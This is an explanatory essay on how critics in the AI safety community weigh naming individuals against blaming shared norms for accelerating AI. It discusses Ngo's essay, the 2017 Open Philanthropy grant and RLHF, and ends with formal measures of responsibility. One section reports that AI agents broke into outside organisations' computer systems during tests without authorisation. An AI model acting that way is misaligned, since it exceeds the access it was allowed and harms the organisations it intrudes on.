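# Criticising Individuals and Criticising the Field in AI Safety Communities

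## The community, its past strategy and why it is disputed

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders, writers and organisations that work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Since about 2010, some of its members have helped to found, fund and staff the companies that now build the most capable AI systems, mostly on the theory that a dangerous technology is safer if people who worry about it help build it. Others in the community think this sped up the development of the technology they all feared. These critics disagree about how to make their case. Some name the researchers, funders and executives whose choices they blame. Others blame norms and incentives that nearly the whole community shared, or think that naming people is unfair or backfires.

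### Who makes up the community

AI safety began as a field outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays and Harry Potter fan fiction drew many of today's researchers into the field, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later brought the subject into academia. Most people there thought it "very fringe" for years, the AI professor David Krueger says in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. So the community built its own training programmes, found its own funders and set up its own places to publish.

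AI safety drew much of its talent and most of its money from two neighbouring movements. Rationalists, many of them first drawn in by Yudkowsky, try to reason more accurately and catch their own biases. Effective altruism (EA) is a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where money and effort do the most good. It started largely with malaria nets and deworming, and later made AI one of its chief concerns. Its best-known funder is Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Transformer, a newsletter whose main funder is Open Philanthropy, counted more than $205 million that the funder had put into AI work since January 2024.

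Outsiders find the groups hard to tell apart. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide from September 2026, separates "safetyists", who do research and campaign, from effective altruists, who mainly fund that work. It lists Yudkowsky as an effective altruist, though he fits its definition of a safetyist. The mistake is easy to make because the same people belong to several groups.

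People in the community also know each other. Paul Christiano, who comes up throughout this dispute, worked on alignment at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center and went on to lead safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, according to Transformer. Holden Karnofsky, who founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, who co-founded the company with her brother Dario, its chief executive. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the leading frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Anyone who criticises a decision at one of them may well be criticising a friend's employer, a former housemate or the spouse of a grant-maker.

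Most of the arguing happens in public and in writing. LessWrong, the rationalists' forum, hosts long posts that readers vote and comment on, and many alignment researchers publish there first. The Alignment Forum, its more selective offshoot, admits only people whom existing members trust, and working in the field is not enough to qualify. Effective altruists use the EA Forum, which has more discussion of grants and careers. Quick exchanges happen on X, and much of the rest appears in newsletters and personal blogs. A critic can publish on any of these within hours, without an editor or referee, and the target often replies in the comments.

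### Alignment, capabilities and the plan to favour one

Alignment research is work meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. One tradition, centred on MIRI, relies on theory. Its researchers wanted to understand what goals and reasoning are before anyone built a powerful system. From the mid-2010s, Christiano did most to set out a rival approach. He supposed that advanced AI might come from enlarging existing kinds of neural network, with no new insight into intelligence, so researchers could start working on alignment with the networks they had. Such experiments need good models, and much of the later dispute arose from that need.

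Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its purpose. It includes larger training runs, better algorithms and tools such as web browsing. Work sincerely aimed at alignment can also be capabilities research, because "alignment" describes the aim of the work and "capabilities" describes its effect.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example. A language model trained only to continue text may answer a question with more questions. In RLHF, people compare the model's answers and mark the better ones. A second model learns from these comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer, and the developers then train the first model to produce answers that score well on this prediction. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of the field by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, quotes a finding from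 OpenAI's work on InstructGPT (2022). Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. This result may overstate the method's benefit, because OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please such raters. Still, a model that does what its user asks is both better aligned and a better product, and people in the field dispute how much RLHF contributed to what came next.

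The community's overall plan was to advance alignment faster than capabilities. Suppose that alignment needs another 20 years of work at the present pace and that dangerous AI is 15 years off, so the solution would come five years late. A project that saves four years of alignment work but brings dangerous AI one year closer would cut that gap to two years, so by this reasoning it is worth doing. But nobody knows these numbers, and the person estimating them often wants to do the project. Not everyone followed the plan, either. Ngo thinks that it hardly guided MIRI, and that it became influential as effective altruists brought in their habit of justifying research directly by its consequences.

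People who reasoned in this way could justify building more capable AI as well as doing alignment research. Some argued that bigger models would give safety researchers something realistic to study, and that it was better for a careful lab to lead than a careless one. Faster progress now might also prevent a more sudden jump later, once unused hardware or investment had built up (an "overhang"). Each of these arguments has serious defenders.

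### The disputed choices, 2010 to 2022

DeepMind was founded first, in 2010. Its co-founder Shane Legg had been an early LessWrong user and had given talks warning about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly whatever a person can. OpenAI followed on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. The founding announcement on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) refers to making AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn's (2015) reprint, in *OpenAI Announced* for the Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation, has "as is possible safely" instead. The difference is small, but it concerns whether AI can be distributed widely and safely, which was the subject of the first objections.

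By 2017 the safety-minded people at OpenAI included Christiano, Dario Amodei and John Schulman, who had all worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early agenda for practical alignment research. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. In return, Karnofsky joined the board and, with one other member, oversaw safety and governance. Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, listed the grant under risks from advanced AI but noted that most of OpenAI's work was then on advancing the state of the art. Some critics later said that the grant had helped bring OpenAI into existence. In an EA Forum thread, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, someone who had gone over the history with Karnofsky put the chance of that at effectively zero, and thought that without the grant OpenAI would probably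 just have raised its next round sooner.

Ngo, a critic, gives the fullest account of what happened inside the labs after that. Amodei led the push from OpenAI's first GPT language model to GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), partly because he thought alignment researchers needed a model strong enough for a real conversation about human values. Safety people disagreed about this, and Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2. Amodei and Christiano also worked on RLHF, which OpenAI first tried on simple simulated tasks and then on language models. Geoffrey Irving, another RLHF researcher, moved to DeepMind and in 2020 helped start its first large language model, Gopher. He then led Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained with RLHF.

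Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Its first paper described a general language assistant as a "laboratory for alignment", which meant building the assistant first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company that builds carefully and still succeeds makes rivals copy its safety practices, because recruits and customers reward those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It works best for the company in the lead, and he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

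OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its direct forerunner was WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Schulman had defended WebGPT as alignment work, arguing that a model able to look things up would be more honest. Ngo counts ChatGPT's launch among the events that have most accelerated AI, because it drew many billions of dollars into the field. But he credits Anthropic with holding back its own chatbot, Claude, until after ChatGPT was out.

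### The early objections

Few people objected in public while these choices were still open. Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read among rationalists, did so within a week of OpenAI's launch, in *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015). He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because he skips the testing. The only hope is that the best researchers all join Dr. Good, but this fails if they publish everything, because Dr. Amoral can download their work and switch it on. Alexander granted that openness made sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, but he doubted that anyone could count on either. He discussed Musk and Altman by name, though gently. He hoped they knew something he did not, and he suspected "an act of desperation" by people who saw a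 race already under way.

Many people worried about AI risk leaned towards openness. Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that the safety community disagreed about openness, and that many in it feared a small group would control AGI. OpenAI's founders had appealed to the same fear.

The other early objection came in the spring of 2017, soon after the Open Philanthropy grant. Ben Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that OpenAI would do harm whether or not its research led towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). If it did, a strong second lab would deprive DeepMind of the comfortable lead that would have let it stop and check its work. If it didn't, OpenAI would draw money, talent and attention away from those working on the real problem. Hoffman pointed out that the grant was larger than the funder's recent grants to MIRI and three other safety organisations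 combined. He thought the research was more likely to be largely irrelevant to superintelligence, but it turned out to be relevant, and his argument about racing between labs has held up well.

Hoffman also wrote that he had found nobody willing to defend OpenAI's original conception as their own opinion. Some commenters soon defended the organisation. Andrew Schreiber answered that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had done far more than OpenAI to start a race, especially in Asia. Another commenter named Google Brain and Facebook's AI laboratory as rivals that Hoffman had left out. A third thought that people would take safety more seriously from an organisation that also did leading research, an argument close to the one Amodei later made for Anthropic.

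The thread also turned personal. Hoffman had praised Christiano, a former housemate, as one of the most careful thinkers on AI safety. A commenter called Christiano the least careful of the serious thinkers and at first declined to argue the point. Christiano replied, asking for at least a hint of the assumptions he had supposedly left unstated. The commenter published a proper critique about two weeks later.

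### Why the dispute sharpened in 2026

For years the question stayed mostly among insiders. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests, without anyone's authorisation. By 30 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for an international framework that could slow development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories thought competition was too intense for any lab to slow down alone. In August OpenAI postponed the largest training run it had ever planned, according to AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026).

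On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a series of posts on X accusing the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Amodei called for a slowdown and promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, as WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports. Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind backed the call. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected it.

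Both sides of the old dispute could use this as evidence. Critics could say that people who had justified building advanced AI as a way to make it safe were now admitting that it was outrunning their ability to control it, and that the employees' petition described the competition Alexander and Hoffman had feared. Defenders could reply that Altman matched Amodei's promise within hours, which is the kind of influence that being a leading developer was supposed to bring. Amodei does not treat his call as an admission of error, either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could have learned little about the dangers from the weak models of that time, whereas extra time now would let them learn a lot from current models.

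The argument about individuals intensified in the same weeks. Ngo's essay, which named people, had appeared in August, and in September Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's non-profit parent. Particular people made the choices of 2010 to 2022: Karnofsky took the board seat, Amodei pushed for larger models, and Irving took the work to DeepMind. But they relied on assumptions that many of their colleagues shared and very few challenged in public. If those choices were mistakes, when should critics name the people who made them, and when should they criticise the shared practice instead?

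## What a criticism can be aimed at

A critic of the AI safety community's past may object to something a person did, an argument they made, the motive behind it, a habit that many people shared, or an organisation. Each objection needs a different kind of evidence, and the people criticised can answer each in a different way. Much of the bad feeling in this dispute comes from critics who can support one objection but write as though they had supported another.

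### Acts, arguments, motives, practices and institutions

An act is something a person did at a particular time, such as taking a board seat, signing a contract or backing a larger training run. To show that it happened, the critic needs a document, a witness or the person's own admission. The person can reply with a correction, which sometimes settles the matter. Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* placed Christiano with Amodei and Irving among those who favoured aggressive scaling at the time of GPT-2. Ngo corrected this in a footnote to *What just happened?*, relying on Christiano's word. People can also answer questions about their acts directly. In September 2026 a commenter under Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* asked whether he had signed a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise a former employer) when he left OpenAI.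 Christiano replied with a timeline and confirmed that he had signed the company's standard agreement.

A critic of an argument has to quote it fairly and show where it fails, and a defender can reply with a better argument or a better reading of the original. Christiano, for instance, has argued that holding back RLHF would create an overhang, because people would underestimate AI for longer. Ngo objects that safety researchers have used this reasoning to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness. Each time, they assume that something else will hold progress back later, but if they speed up everything, nothing will be left to do so. A commenter replied that Ngo had misunderstood the argument. In the commenter's version, starting early does bring powerful AI sooner, but the world has less hardware at that point, so AI passes through its most dangerous levels more slowly.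 Readers can judge this dispute without knowing Christiano's motives.

Claims about motive or character are much harder to support. The critic needs some sign that the stated reason was not the real one, such as a later choice that contradicts it. Ngo's clearest example is Altman, who argued to him in person, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress towards AGI would help to relieve an overhang of unused computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add computing power. That is real evidence of insincerity, though Altman might have changed his mind. A person accused of a bad motive has few good replies, because a dishonest person would deny it too. The best reply is probably a record of choices that required some sacrifice.

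A shared practice is something that many people do, or let others do without comment. One vivid case does not show that a practice was common, so the critic has to look at a fair range of cases, including people who behaved differently. Defenders can reply that the critic chose unusual cases, or that the practice did more good than harm. No single person has to answer for a shared practice, so people who took part can escape blame along with those who did not.

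Institutions have rules, budgets and officers, so a critic can point to a rule and somebody has the authority to change it. In the comments under Ngo's essay, a former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who joined in 2018, described one such case. The company advised researchers to answer questions about existential risk by calling such talk science-fiction alarmism and adding that DeepMind's AI would be "safe by design". Staff needed months of internal advocacy to change this guidance. The commenter says the early resistance came from the middle layers of the organisation rather than from the top. The comment blames nobody by name, but it does name several colleagues who helped to improve matters.

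### Ngo's essay as a mixed case

Ngo's essay addresses all of these. He uses "pragmatic alignment" to refer to people who used or accepted arguments from consequences about how to make AGI go well, and who almost never called out the misuse of such arguments. He argues that they helped OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic push hard towards AGI in the name of safety, until the distinction between alignment and capabilities research had lost most of its meaning.

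Ngo's main claim in the essay is that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals, which he calls "pessimization", cannot be trusted with great power, and that communities that fail to hold them accountable cannot be trusted with it either. This claim does not rest on whether all this was bad for the world, which Ngo says he cannot reliably work out.

He thinks two things went wrong. First, individuals could always find some possible future in which their project helped, so money, prestige or the wish to matter could decide which future they thought about. Second, the community was extremely afraid of criticising powerful people in public and strongly expected critics to assume good faith. As a result, people could not openly establish who was fooling themselves and who was lying, and Altman, and to a lesser extent Amodei, got the benefit of the doubt for years.

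The essay names many people. At OpenAI, Ngo discusses Christiano, Amodei, Irving and Jan Leike for their work on RLHF and language models, and Schulman for WebGPT, along with three researchers who joined that project for alignment reasons. At DeepMind, he discusses Legg, who founded both a technical safety team and a secretive team aimed at AGI (Ngo's friends there called it the "danger team"), and Irving, for his part in Gopher. At Anthropic, he concentrates on Amodei, and he suspects that Leike played a significant part in the push to automate alignment research. Ngo also praises some of the people he names. He admires Chris Olah's early work on what happens inside neural networks, and thinks events have borne out Christiano's prediction of a gradual rise in AI abilities.

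Christiano still gets the most attention. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and led alignment research there, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). Ngo complains that Christiano joined projects that other people were justifying for quite different reasons, and that he did not correct people who then took his reputation for careful thought as support for OpenAI's whole strategy. Ngo looked for critical public statements from those years and found only an endorsement of OpenAI's safety team.

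Many others at OpenAI also kept quiet. Ngo writes in a footnote that he himself and most alignment researchers there did no better than Christiano, and that he singles Christiano out as the most influential. In September, Ngo wrote under Christiano's statement that Christiano's worldview was the biggest single influence on the strategy of Constellation, a hub for AI safety organisations and researchers. A commenter doubted that Christiano was still so influential, since he seemed to have largely stopped posting on LessWrong and on Constellation's Slack around the time he joined the US government. Influence is a sensible reason to examine someone's choices first, but it doesn't show that those choices were worse than other people's, and a reader who skips the footnote could easily conclude that they were.

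Ngo also criticises himself. He reread a post by Adam Shimi, one of the few early ones to raise the community's reluctance to challenge AI companies, and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He also says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined the company. These admissions are his best evidence for his claim about fear, because they are first-hand and reflect badly on him. Much of his other evidence is people's silence, which is harder to interpret because some of them may have thought that OpenAI was doing the right thing. After Christiano left OpenAI, the agreement he had signed gave him another reason to stay silent.

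Ngo repeatedly declines to judge individuals. He says it is hard to know what led any given person to accept an argument, and that he does not know which of the people who wrote Anthropic's first paper were sincere. A commenter pointed out that Christiano and Jacob Hilton had left OpenAI for a small theory organisation, which fits badly with the idea that people wanted to have a lot of influence. Ngo did not want to speculate much about individuals, because he had little data on them and thought the general pattern was strong enough without it.

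One can know more about a group than about any of its members. If nearly everyone at three companies concludes that safety requires the work their employer wanted anyway, one may reasonably suspect bias without being able to say who was biased. But companies also attract people who already believe in the work, which would produce the same agreement without bias. So the suspicion needs more support than Ngo gives it in that reply. Elsewhere in the comments, he also questions an individual's motives, saying that he has to treat Christiano as basically defending his past self when Christiano writes about RLHF.

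Two replies show how differently readers can respond to such an essay. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI on tasks that people struggle to check), went through Christiano's choices and found that he would have made the same ones. He accepted that he should change course if those choices had made things worse, and asked for a more careful analysis of whether they had. A researcher from OpenAI's reinforcement learning team agreed with much of the history but did not recognise their own reasoning in it, and mainly concluded that they had been right all along. Marks could compare himself with one person who had made specific decisions, whereas it is easier for a reader to be an exception to a description of a whole field.

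Another commenter made Marks's point about the size of the harm more sharply. The people being criticised had mostly thought that the benefits of their work could outweigh some acceleration, so the commenter argued that anyone who says they failed by their own standards has to weigh those benefits against the acceleration. Ngo replied that nobody can reliably evaluate such counterfactuals, and that he cared more about how far people had been rationalising. Much of the essay's evidence concerns acts and arguments, but its conclusion depends heavily on motives, for which it has the least evidence.

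### The argument for naming

Suppose a critic cares only about the field and has no wish to embarrass anyone. There is still an argument that the critic has to name people. It has three premises:

1. A claim about a pattern needs cases that readers can check.
2. Cases that readers can check involve identifiable people.
3. A critic who disguises a case either removes the details that made it evidence or leaves enough of them for insiders to recognise the person.

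If these are all true, the critic must either name somebody or ask readers to take the pattern on trust.

The discussion under Christiano's statement shows why the first premise is attractive. One commenter complained that Ngo, Yudkowsky and others had begun to attack "a nebulous outgroup", the effective altruists, for its moral failings. In the example the commenter liked least, the critic had called the group immoral without identifying anyone who had lied, so nobody could check or rebut the charge.

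But some patterns show up in measurements. *Safetywashing*, a paper on safety benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), found that about half of the benchmarks it tested were highly correlated with models' general capabilities, as one of its researchers reported under Ngo's essay. A lab could therefore improve its safety scores on those benchmarks largely by making its models more capable. This is evidence that the field blurred safety with capabilities, and a critic can cite it without discussing anyone's life. It doesn't show why researchers chose those benchmarks, or whether colleagues saw the problem and kept quiet. So for claims about what people produced, the first premise is true only if a dataset counts as a case, while for claims about how people reasoned or what they were afraid to say, the critic will usually need episodes from somebody's life.

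The second premise is too strong, because a case can also be a paper, a product or a rule. For example, the conclusion Ngo draws from Anthropic's "laboratory for alignment" paper doesn't depend on who wrote it. DeepMind's guidance on existential risk is another example. A critic can also always use their own conduct, as Ngo did with his downvote, without harming anyone else. These substitutes don't work when the claim is that leading people failed to speak up, because the critic then has to say which people, and one confession cannot show that the failing was common.

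Finally, disguising someone's identity works only for some people. Ngo quotes an unnamed researcher who described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". The remark is useful evidence about where ChatGPT came from and doesn't obviously reveal who said it, though readers have to rely on Ngo's word. But a phrase like "a researcher who led alignment work at OpenAI and later joined the US government" wouldn't hide anyone's identity in a community this small. The third premise is therefore nearly right about prominent people but fairly weak for junior ones.

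With these repairs, the argument supports a narrower conclusion, that a critic who claims the field reasoned badly or stayed silent has good grounds for naming a few prominent people and citing what they did and wrote. It doesn't similarly support claims about people's motives, because the whole case for naming people was that readers could check the criticism, and motives are the hardest thing for them to check. Ngo gives a separate reason for concentrating on a few people, which is that others can improve much more easily when a handful of leaders behave well. That is plausible, but it is at least as much a reason to name good examples as bad ones.

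### The penalty for writing things down

Ngo thanks Christiano for recording his thoughts in enough detail that a critic can try, a decade later, to trace what went wrong. He also warns that many others influenced events in "less legible ways that make accountability harder". Around 2018 Amodei wrote a long document arguing that enough computing power would produce most of the progress in AI, but he never released it. Carl Shulman, an early thinker about AI risk, seems to have had similar ideas about a more practical approach to alignment but did not publish them until much later. So Ngo tells the story mainly through Christiano's posts.

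Judging researchers by their published reasoning creates a selection problem, because those who publish more of it expose more of their mistakes. Suppose two researchers each make ten bad judgements over a decade, and one publishes the reasoning behind eight of them while the other publishes the reasoning behind one. A critic who reads everything in print will find eight mistakes by the first researcher and one by the second. Younger colleagues who see this may well decide to write less, which would leave later critics with less reasoning to examine.

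Choosing people by their influence does not avoid the problem, because influence through published writing is the easiest kind to see. Someone who shaped a lab's plans in meetings and private documents may have mattered more and left almost no trace. Christiano may have been the most influential person in Ngo's story, but his published record makes both his influence and his errors easy to find.

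A critic can try to correct for this by looking beyond published arguments. Ngo draws on two books by journalists, conversations with former colleagues and his own memories to say a good deal about Amodei, Irving and Legg. These sources are less reliable, though. He inferred one claim about Amodei from Amodei's senior position on a paper, and withdrew it when readers produced contrary evidence. So people who leave a thin record get less criticism, and the criticism they do get is more likely to be wrong.

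Christiano's candour exposed him to criticism, but Ngo also complains that he did not write up his case for working on RLHF at the time, which made it hard to criticise while it still mattered. This complaint seems right, because people gain less by saying nothing when critics treat silence as a fault and give credit for a clear record, even if the reasoning in it was bad.

The record also leaves out people who held back. Jan Kulveit, who works with the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague, gave an example in the comments. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed giving language models room to write out their thinking, and building software around them to make them better at acting on their own. These looked like easy ways to advance capabilities, so the group wrote nothing about them and went back to theory. Kulveit says it got roughly no credit for this and had trouble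 keeping people and finding money until its funding grew in 2026. He added that Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo holds up as a model of integrity, became widely known partly because he had first joined OpenAI. In Kulveit's view, a more far-sighted Kokotajlo would have stayed away, and fewer people would have heard of him. Ngo agreed that communities should give credit for steps not taken, but another commenter pointed out that anyone can claim not to have done something.

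### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is a good test of these distinctions because an institution made the decision and a named officer, Karnofsky, took the board seat. The main source is the funder's own announcement, *OpenAI general support* (2017).

Nobody disputes the acts. OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing general support and a partnership. Karnofsky planned to visit the company about once a week and to encourage alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, remembers the mood a little differently, with Altman casually inviting the funder to join in rather than selling a board seat to get the money. The two accounts may describe different stages.

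People dispute what difference Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board made. Moskovitz, who reviewed the history with Karnofsky, says it is hard to establish what any one board member changes. He says Karnofsky made space for concerns about safety and governance and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but he was not sure what else he could legally share. This is limited evidence from someone friendly to Karnofsky. Better evidence would also have to be about Karnofsky by name, because he held the seat.

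The argument for the grant can be criticised without any of this. Open Philanthropy thought that supporting OpenAI was probably good in itself, but said that the case for the grant depended on the partnership. It predicted that if AI that could transform the world arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. That prediction has held up very well. The assumption that being close to OpenAI would bring influence over it is weaker. A critic could accept the prediction and still ask why such an important company would listen to Open Philanthropy.

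Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, criticised the exchange between the two organisations. He reasoned that if the money was too little to matter much to OpenAI, OpenAI must have been getting something else for the seat. He thought this was social backing, with a leading funder vouching for OpenAI as a safety project. The criticism was of institutions, but it still bore on particular people. The first commenter first disclosed a friendship with "the strongest link" between the two organisations, then told Hoffman that he was putting too much weight on one side of the matter.

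The announcement also contains facts that critics could use to attack Karnofsky's motives. Amodei and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was by then engaged to Daniela Amodei. These facts show only that he could have been biased towards funding his friends. They are equally consistent with his having come to know and trust OpenAI's researchers by talking to them for years. To show that he was biased, a critic would need further evidence, such as evidence that he dismissed unwelcome advice or held labs where he didn't know the researchers to a stricter standard.

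The same facts support a much stronger criticism of the institution. Open Philanthropy judged that OpenAI and DeepMind best met its criteria, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and at least two of those advisers were OpenAI employees. The announcement does not identify which advisers gave that view or mention whether any recused themselves. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the announcement before it was published. One can object to this arrangement while believing that everyone involved was honest. Open Philanthropy could respond by explaining who had advised on what or by changing its rules for the next grant, and neither response would require Karnofsky to prove his motives.

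Critics cannot tell from one grant whether it belongs to a wider practice of seeking influence over AI companies by joining or paying them. But this grant is a strong case to consider alongside others, because the funder wrote down its reasoning in general terms. It thought that close involvement with a leading AI company was likely among the most effective ways to get more safety work done. It also disclosed the shared house, the engagement and the advisers' jobs. If a more secretive funder had made the same grant for the same reasons, critics might have known little more than the amount.

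Open Philanthropy promised to review the grant's results informally each year and planned a deeper review after three years if it considered renewing the grant. It said it would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, and whether OpenAI looked like a significant positive force for reducing risk. Detailed public answers would do more to settle the argument than speculation about Karnofsky's household. Moskovitz's forum comments answer only a small part of these questions, and Ngo lists Karnofsky among the influential people who have yet to publish a retrospective on their choices.

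## How much of a shared outcome belongs to one person

Even if everyone agreed that safety researchers had sped up AI, a critic would still have to show how much of this any one of them was responsible for. RLHF is a good example because so many people worked on it. According to Christiano's retrospective, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he first wrote about the idea in 2015 and began building it at OpenAI in 2017. Amodei, then his manager, convinced him to use real human feedback straight away instead of simulated feedback. Irving started a larger team in 2018 to apply the method to language models. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, Ryan Lowe led the work to put the results into products, and Schulman's team later built ChatGPT. If launching ChatGPT did harm, a critic would have to work out how much of it to attribute to each of them.

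### Many hands and the missing culprit

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described what he called the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. He thought the usual answers, putting all the responsibility on the person at the top or spreading it over the whole group, distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge each official personally, by what they had caused and what they had willed. Officials can offer excuses on either ground, and he thought democratic accountability depends on knowing when those excuses are good.

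The usual excuse for building advanced AI is that someone else would have done it otherwise. This is often true, and Ngo accepts a version of it. The journalist Karen Hao argues in *Empire of AI* that OpenAI's huge language models could only have come from OpenAI, and Ngo thinks she is wrong, because computing power was getting cheaper anyway. But when several people could each have done the same thing, each can point to the others and correctly say that their own choice made no difference, even though together they caused the whole outcome.

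Ngo replies in *What just happened?* by asking who the "someone else" was. He doesn't remember how the ChatGPT team justified the launch in safety terms, but he expects they thought others would do it if they didn't. In 2022 the other developers closest to releasing something similar were Anthropic, with Claude, and DeepMind, with Sparrow. People who described their work as alignment had been deeply involved in both, and Ngo says they too told themselves that someone else would do it anyway. He calls this a "colossal coordination failure".

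That is a good reply to the excuse when my replacement is a former colleague who reads the same forum and is worried about the same danger, because we could have talked. If my replacement is a stranger who doesn't care what I think, I may have to treat the outcome as fixed. The reply also assumes that the community was able to act together. One commenter under the essay described the community as a messy network of ideas, relationships and money with no rules about who belongs, and doubted that it could keep to any restriction even if 80% of its members agreed.

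People also apply the excuse selectively. Another commenter accused those who think speeding everything up makes AI safer of "accounting fraud", because they assume that the good effects of their work would not have happened without it, but that the bad effects would have. Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had noticed something similar in arguments about RLHF. The people who told him it would do little for AI companies' profits also told him that nobody else was likely to do the work.

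In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, someone argued that Christiano's work on RLHF must have been neutral if others would have developed it anyway. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner matters a lot", and that this is the main kind of effect anyone has in science and engineering. If so, it is also the main way a researcher can do harm, and the defence that someone else would have done the work is incomplete without knowing how much later they would have done it.

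### Three ways to measure a share

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if one person had acted differently. It is the natural measure for someone deciding whether to take a job. But when people share an outcome, their counterfactual impacts can all be zero, as just described, or add up to more than the whole outcome. If a company needed both of its founders, each founder's counterfactual impact is the whole company, so together they get credit for two companies.

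The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids both problems by dividing the outcome among the participants. If they join one at a time, each can be credited with the change in the outcome when they join. A person's Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order of joining. In symbols, if v(S) is the outcome that a group S would produce alone, person i's Shapley value is the average of v(S with i) − v(S) over all the orders, where S is whoever joined before i. The shares always add up to the total, so the two founders get half a company each.

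A third measure, the degree of responsibility, comes from computer science. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) begin with the idea that a voter is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. They define a person's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the fewest other changes needed to make that person's act decisive. In a 6–5 vote, any one of the six winning voters could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch sides before one voter's choice mattered, so k is 5 and each has a responsibility of 1/6.

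Anyone whose act was one of the causes has a degree of responsibility above zero. These degrees aren't shares of the outcome, since six voters can each have a responsibility of 1 for the same election win.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Three labs, all founded by people worried about AI risk, each build a chatbot. Any one chatbot is enough to set off a rush of investment that brings dangerous AI 24 months closer, and a second or third adds nothing.

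If one lab had held back, the other two would have produced the same rush, so each lab's counterfactual impact is 0. The Shapley value averages what each lab adds over every possible order of the labs. The first lab in an order adds all 24 months and the others add nothing. Each lab comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets 8 months. A lab's choice would be decisive only if the other two held back, so k is 2 and each lab's degree of responsibility is 1/3. If all three had held back, they would have prevented the whole 24 months.

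If there is also a fourth lab, run by people who have no interest in AI risk and would have built the chatbot just as soon, the 24 months divide into four Shapley shares of 6 months, and each lab's responsibility falls to 1/4. These changes are small, but what the three safety-minded labs could have achieved together falls from 24 months to nothing. This is why it matters so much whether Ngo is right about who the "someone else" was.

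The outside lab might also have been slower. Suppose it would have reached the same point nine months after the others, and so would have brought dangerous AI only 15 months closer on its own. Then the three labs could have delayed dangerous AI by nine months if they had held back together.

| Invented case | One safety-minded lab's counterfactual impact | Its Shapley value | Its degree of responsibility | Joint counterfactual impact of all three |
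|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three safety-minded labs only | 0 | 8 months | 1/3 | 24 months |
| An equally fast outside lab as well | 0 | 6 months | 1/4 | 0 |
| An outside lab nine months slower | 0 | 6.75 months | 1/3 | 9 months |

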